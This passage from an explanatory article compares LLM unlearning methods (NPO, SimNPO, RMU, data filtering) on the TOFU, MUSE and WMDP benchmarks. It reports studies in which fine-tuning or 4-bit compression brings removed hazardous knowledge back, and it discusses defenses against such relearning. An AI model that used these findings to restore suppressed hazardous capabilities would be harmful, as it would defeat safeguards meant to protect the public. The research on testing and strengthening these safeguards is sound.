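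Fan and colleagues also ran a comparison on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table gives the results for news. Privacy leakage measures how easily someone could detect that the forget set was in the training data, and zero is ideal.

| Model | Repeats forgotten text | Answers questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Answers questions on retained articles |
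|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 108.91 | 37.58 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 72.93 | 39.65 |

NPO nearly stopped the model from reciting the articles but left most of its knowledge of what they reported. SimNPO removed more of that knowledge, though less than retraining did, and both methods scored far from zero on privacy. SimNPO had a clearer advantage on the Harry Potter books, scoring 48.27 on retained knowledge, compared with 23.71 for NPO and 67.01 for the original model.

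### How NPO compares with later methods

NPO and SimNPO remain standard baselines, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* tested against both in November 2026. In the broadest comparison on TOFU, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials. It combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility so that a low score on any one pulls down the total. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU (0.52), which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. NPO scored 0.15, and gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.009.

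NPO's low total comes almost entirely from privacy, where it scored 0.06, against 0.52 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility. Without the privacy score, the same formula would rank NPO above SimNPO. But a higher forgetting score is not always better. The retrained model scored only 0.31, because a model that was never trained on information about an author can still guess some answers. SimNPO came close to that at 0.32, while NPO scored well above it, and unusually unlikely answers can reveal that someone tried to remove them. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

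Several papers find that NPO reduces utility more than its first results suggested. In an experiment in *IMU* (2025), accuracy on the forget set quickly fell to about 2% and stayed there, but utility kept falling, from 92.01% to 85.89%, as one would expect from a method that slows the drift without stopping it. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 43.7 after NPO and to 49.5 after SimNPO. With four of the other methods tested, the score stayed above 57.

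Other papers criticize NPO for forgetting too little or too slowly. *UPCORE* (2025) needed many more epochs to reach the same amount of forgetting with NPO. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that NPO may leave unwanted knowledge behind because its push is weak and its loss does not define what the model should forget beyond the given examples. These criticisms are compatible with the findings on lost utility, since the balance between forgetting and utility depends on β, the retain loss and the length of training.

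*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) extended five existing methods with a term that acts on the model's internal representations, and got its best results on MUSE with SimNPO. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that NPO and SimNPO both work by pushing a model away from its original state, and that this inevitably reduces utility somewhat.

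## Can such methods remove hazardous knowledge from a model?

In TOFU, everything a model knows about Hina Ameen comes from 20 questions and answers, and nothing else in its training data depends on them. A developer who wants a model to lose knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon has no comparable list of what to remove. The relevant facts are scattered through papers, textbooks and web pages, among trillions of tokens that nobody has labeled. The developer usually has no retrained model to compare with either. Fan and colleagues had none when they tested SimNPO on hazardous knowledge, so they could measure whether the model stopped answering correctly but not whether it behaved like one that had never learned the material.

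Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with useful science. Someone developing a gene therapy needs to know which viruses carry genes efficiently into cells, and a question about this appears in a standard test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

A model might also infer a missing fact from what remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge absent from their training data, and that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Another possible route is out-of-context reasoning, in which the model associates a deleted fact with related ones it still has. This is an inference from experiments by Huang, Mei and their co-authors with invented people and simple patterns. They did not test whether a model could reconstruct scientific knowledge this way, which would probably be much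 harder.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

In March 2024, a month before the NPO paper, Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), subject experts wrote the biology questions to cover facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

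WMDP measures factual knowledge. Helping someone build a weapon may also require a model to interpret images or use software tools, which the questions don't test. The questions are also partly guessable, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions.

Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a few layers so that their activations (the numbers they pass to the next layer) move toward a random direction on hazardous text but stay near their original values on ordinary text. The later layers then receive noise when the subject is hazardous.

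Fan and colleagues compared RMU with NPO and SimNPO on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights. MMLU, the test of general knowledge, also has four choices per question.

| Model | WMDP biology questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% |
| RMU | 32% | 57% |
| NPO | 26% | 44% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 48% |

NPO and SimNPO brought the model almost to the level of guessing on hazardous questions, but they also removed much of its general knowledge. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, the model's MMLU score fell by about 44% with NPO and 32% with SimNPO, against 6% with RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three layers, while the other two methods change the whole network. They acknowledge that the loss of utility is especially evident when the aim is to remove a capability. SimNPO improved on NPO here, but RMU was the better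 choice for most purposes.

MMLU can also miss side effects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues applied NPO to a model's refusals of one category of harmful request. The model's refusal rate on a test of religious bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, while its MMLU score dropped by only about one point.

Fan and colleagues also tested relearning, though on TOFU's invented authors. They trained a model to unlearn the 5% forget set and then fine-tuned it on a fifth of that set, choosing either random questions or those with the shortest answers. Forget quality fell as fine-tuning continued, but it started higher and fell more slowly with SimNPO than with NPO. NPO did worst when the relearned answers were short. Before relearning, its forget quality was already lower on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

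### Deletion or suppression?

A model that scores 26% on WMDP may have lost the knowledge, or its weights may still encode answers it no longer gives. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further. As *K-Bench* (2026) points out, methods that alter the weights rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to measure what knowledge remains.

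Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. If a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look the same as they would if the year had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. This can't be checked directly, so they designed an indirect test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event does not help a model guess the date of another, so any improvement on the held-out facts must come from information still in the weights.

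They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For every method, if unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining.

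Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. They taught it random birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them. The model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but most of it after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They used only one dataset of this kind, but TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about invented people. Success on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in a model's original training, which is the normal source of hazardous knowledge.

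Deeb and Roger did not test NPO, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested both NPO and SimNPO on the WMDP biology questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After unlearning, the model scored 28% with NPO, 34% with SimNPO and 26% with RMU. In most of the training settings they tried, further training brought all three versions back above 60% within an average of 70 steps. Unlearning with SimNPO took about as many steps to undo as unlearning with NPO, so SimNPO did not show the advantage it had on invented authors.

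In a test like this, the further training might teach the model the material from scratch, a weakness that Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid. The speed of the recovery makes such new learning unlikely, especially since models learn this kind of material slowly when they have never seen it.

Suppressed knowledge may also come back without an attacker. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so it runs on cheaper hardware. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss's weights at 4.25 bits each. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, in tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. A developer could therefore find that unlearning worked in the full model, then release a compressed version in which the knowledge has returned.

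### Making the forgetting last

Researchers have responded with methods designed to survive further training. One approach relies on the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent must take steps small enough to remain stable in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, so it progresses slowly along the flattest directions. Let κ again be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, with the step size set to suit the sharpest direction, each step removes a fraction 1/κ of the error along the flattest direction. Halving that error takes about 7 steps if κ is 10 and about 700 if κ is 1,000. A developer who could raise κ for hazardous material alone would slow the relearning of that material without affecting other training.

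In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that a large κ is not enough to prevent relearning, because the loss can still fall quickly along the steep directions. Their method also makes the loss on harmful material nearly flat around the released weights, so each step of relearning achieves little. When they retrained a model that had unlearned with NPO, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51%, but it stayed at 26% when they added their defense.

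This is a large improvement against the attacks they tried, but slower relearning does not show that the knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues, who built their own curvature-based defense, proved that a broad class of methods that work by slowing training has a fundamental limit. An attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore the normal speed, though this makes the model larger. They also doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, since a flatter loss allows larger training steps. Nguyen and colleagues think the limit applies to defenses based purely on curvature and supports adding flat regions. Their defense still needs to be tested by attackers who know how it works.

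An earlier attempt to strengthen NPO trains the model toward weights where small changes do little to bring the forgotten answers back. In an independent comparison by Rosati and colleagues, this version took between 43 and 73 steps on average to return above 60%, compared with between 40 and 66 for ordinary NPO at the same settings.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. In unlearning terms, this produces the retrained model directly, to the extent that the filter finds everything in the forget set.

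O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on biological threats. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and they saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

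Before any tampering, the filtered models were not clearly better than models with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts the activations for hazardous text. Filtering did slightly better when models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and slightly worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But filtered models held up better under further training. They resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the filtering.

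These results also help interpret the relearning tests on NPO. If thousands of steps are not enough to teach this material to a model that has never seen it, the few dozen steps that restored the unlearned models' scores probably uncovered knowledge the models still had. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different models and training settings.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training in absolute terms, and that an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data. Their models were also much weaker than the leading open ones. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

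A more recent experiment makes filtering alone look weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table shows the results for models with about one billion weights.

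| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering whole documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

A hundred thousand tokens is far fewer than the 300 million that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted, but the two experiments measured different things. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their vocabulary and style, which a model may learn faster than specialized facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, so the filtered model probably learned a good deal of it from the remaining documents.

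The last row of the table is surprising because gradient ascent wrecks a model when applied after training. Glarou and Jaggi applied one step of it to medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training, so that the ordinary training could repair the damage along the way. General performance hardly suffered, but the model became somewhat worse at biology. The method's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. This trend may not continue in models hundreds of times larger.

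Both filtering and suppression during training require the developer to know in advance what is dangerous. *Pristine Models* (2026), which studies image generators, found that keeping restricted concepts apart during training worked better than removing them later. But it concludes that removal will remain necessary, because new restrictions can arise after a model is finished. Unlearning may be the only affordable way to change what an existing large model knows.

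### Unlearning as one safeguard among several

Safety doesn't always require deleting information completely. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough, although they consider deletion the safer goal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists attack. Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who holds the weights. If a company runs a model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, customers can't use the retraining that defeated NPO in these tests. Suppression then adds to the company's other safeguards, such as refusals and filters on what users send and receive. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer rely on those filters or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

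Methods applied after training can also protect against an attack that filtering does not stop. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats, as a search tool might. The filtered models used the passages to answer well, but models with circuit breaking mostly did not. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either alone. Every defense they tested still failed against further training combined with supplied passages.

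Mei contributed in an unspecified role to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data and later trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. It also simulated an attack by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biological and chemical tasks and for cybersecurity. An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's framework for severe risks.

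The result does not show that filtering made the model safe, because the model's general limitations may explain much of the outcome. OpenAI reused filters designed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, yet the cybersecurity version also stayed below the threshold. Isolating the effect of the filters would require a similar model trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI also reports that, on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without that fine-tuning. It took this as evidence that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, a judgment about added risk rather than how much hazardous knowledge the model contains.
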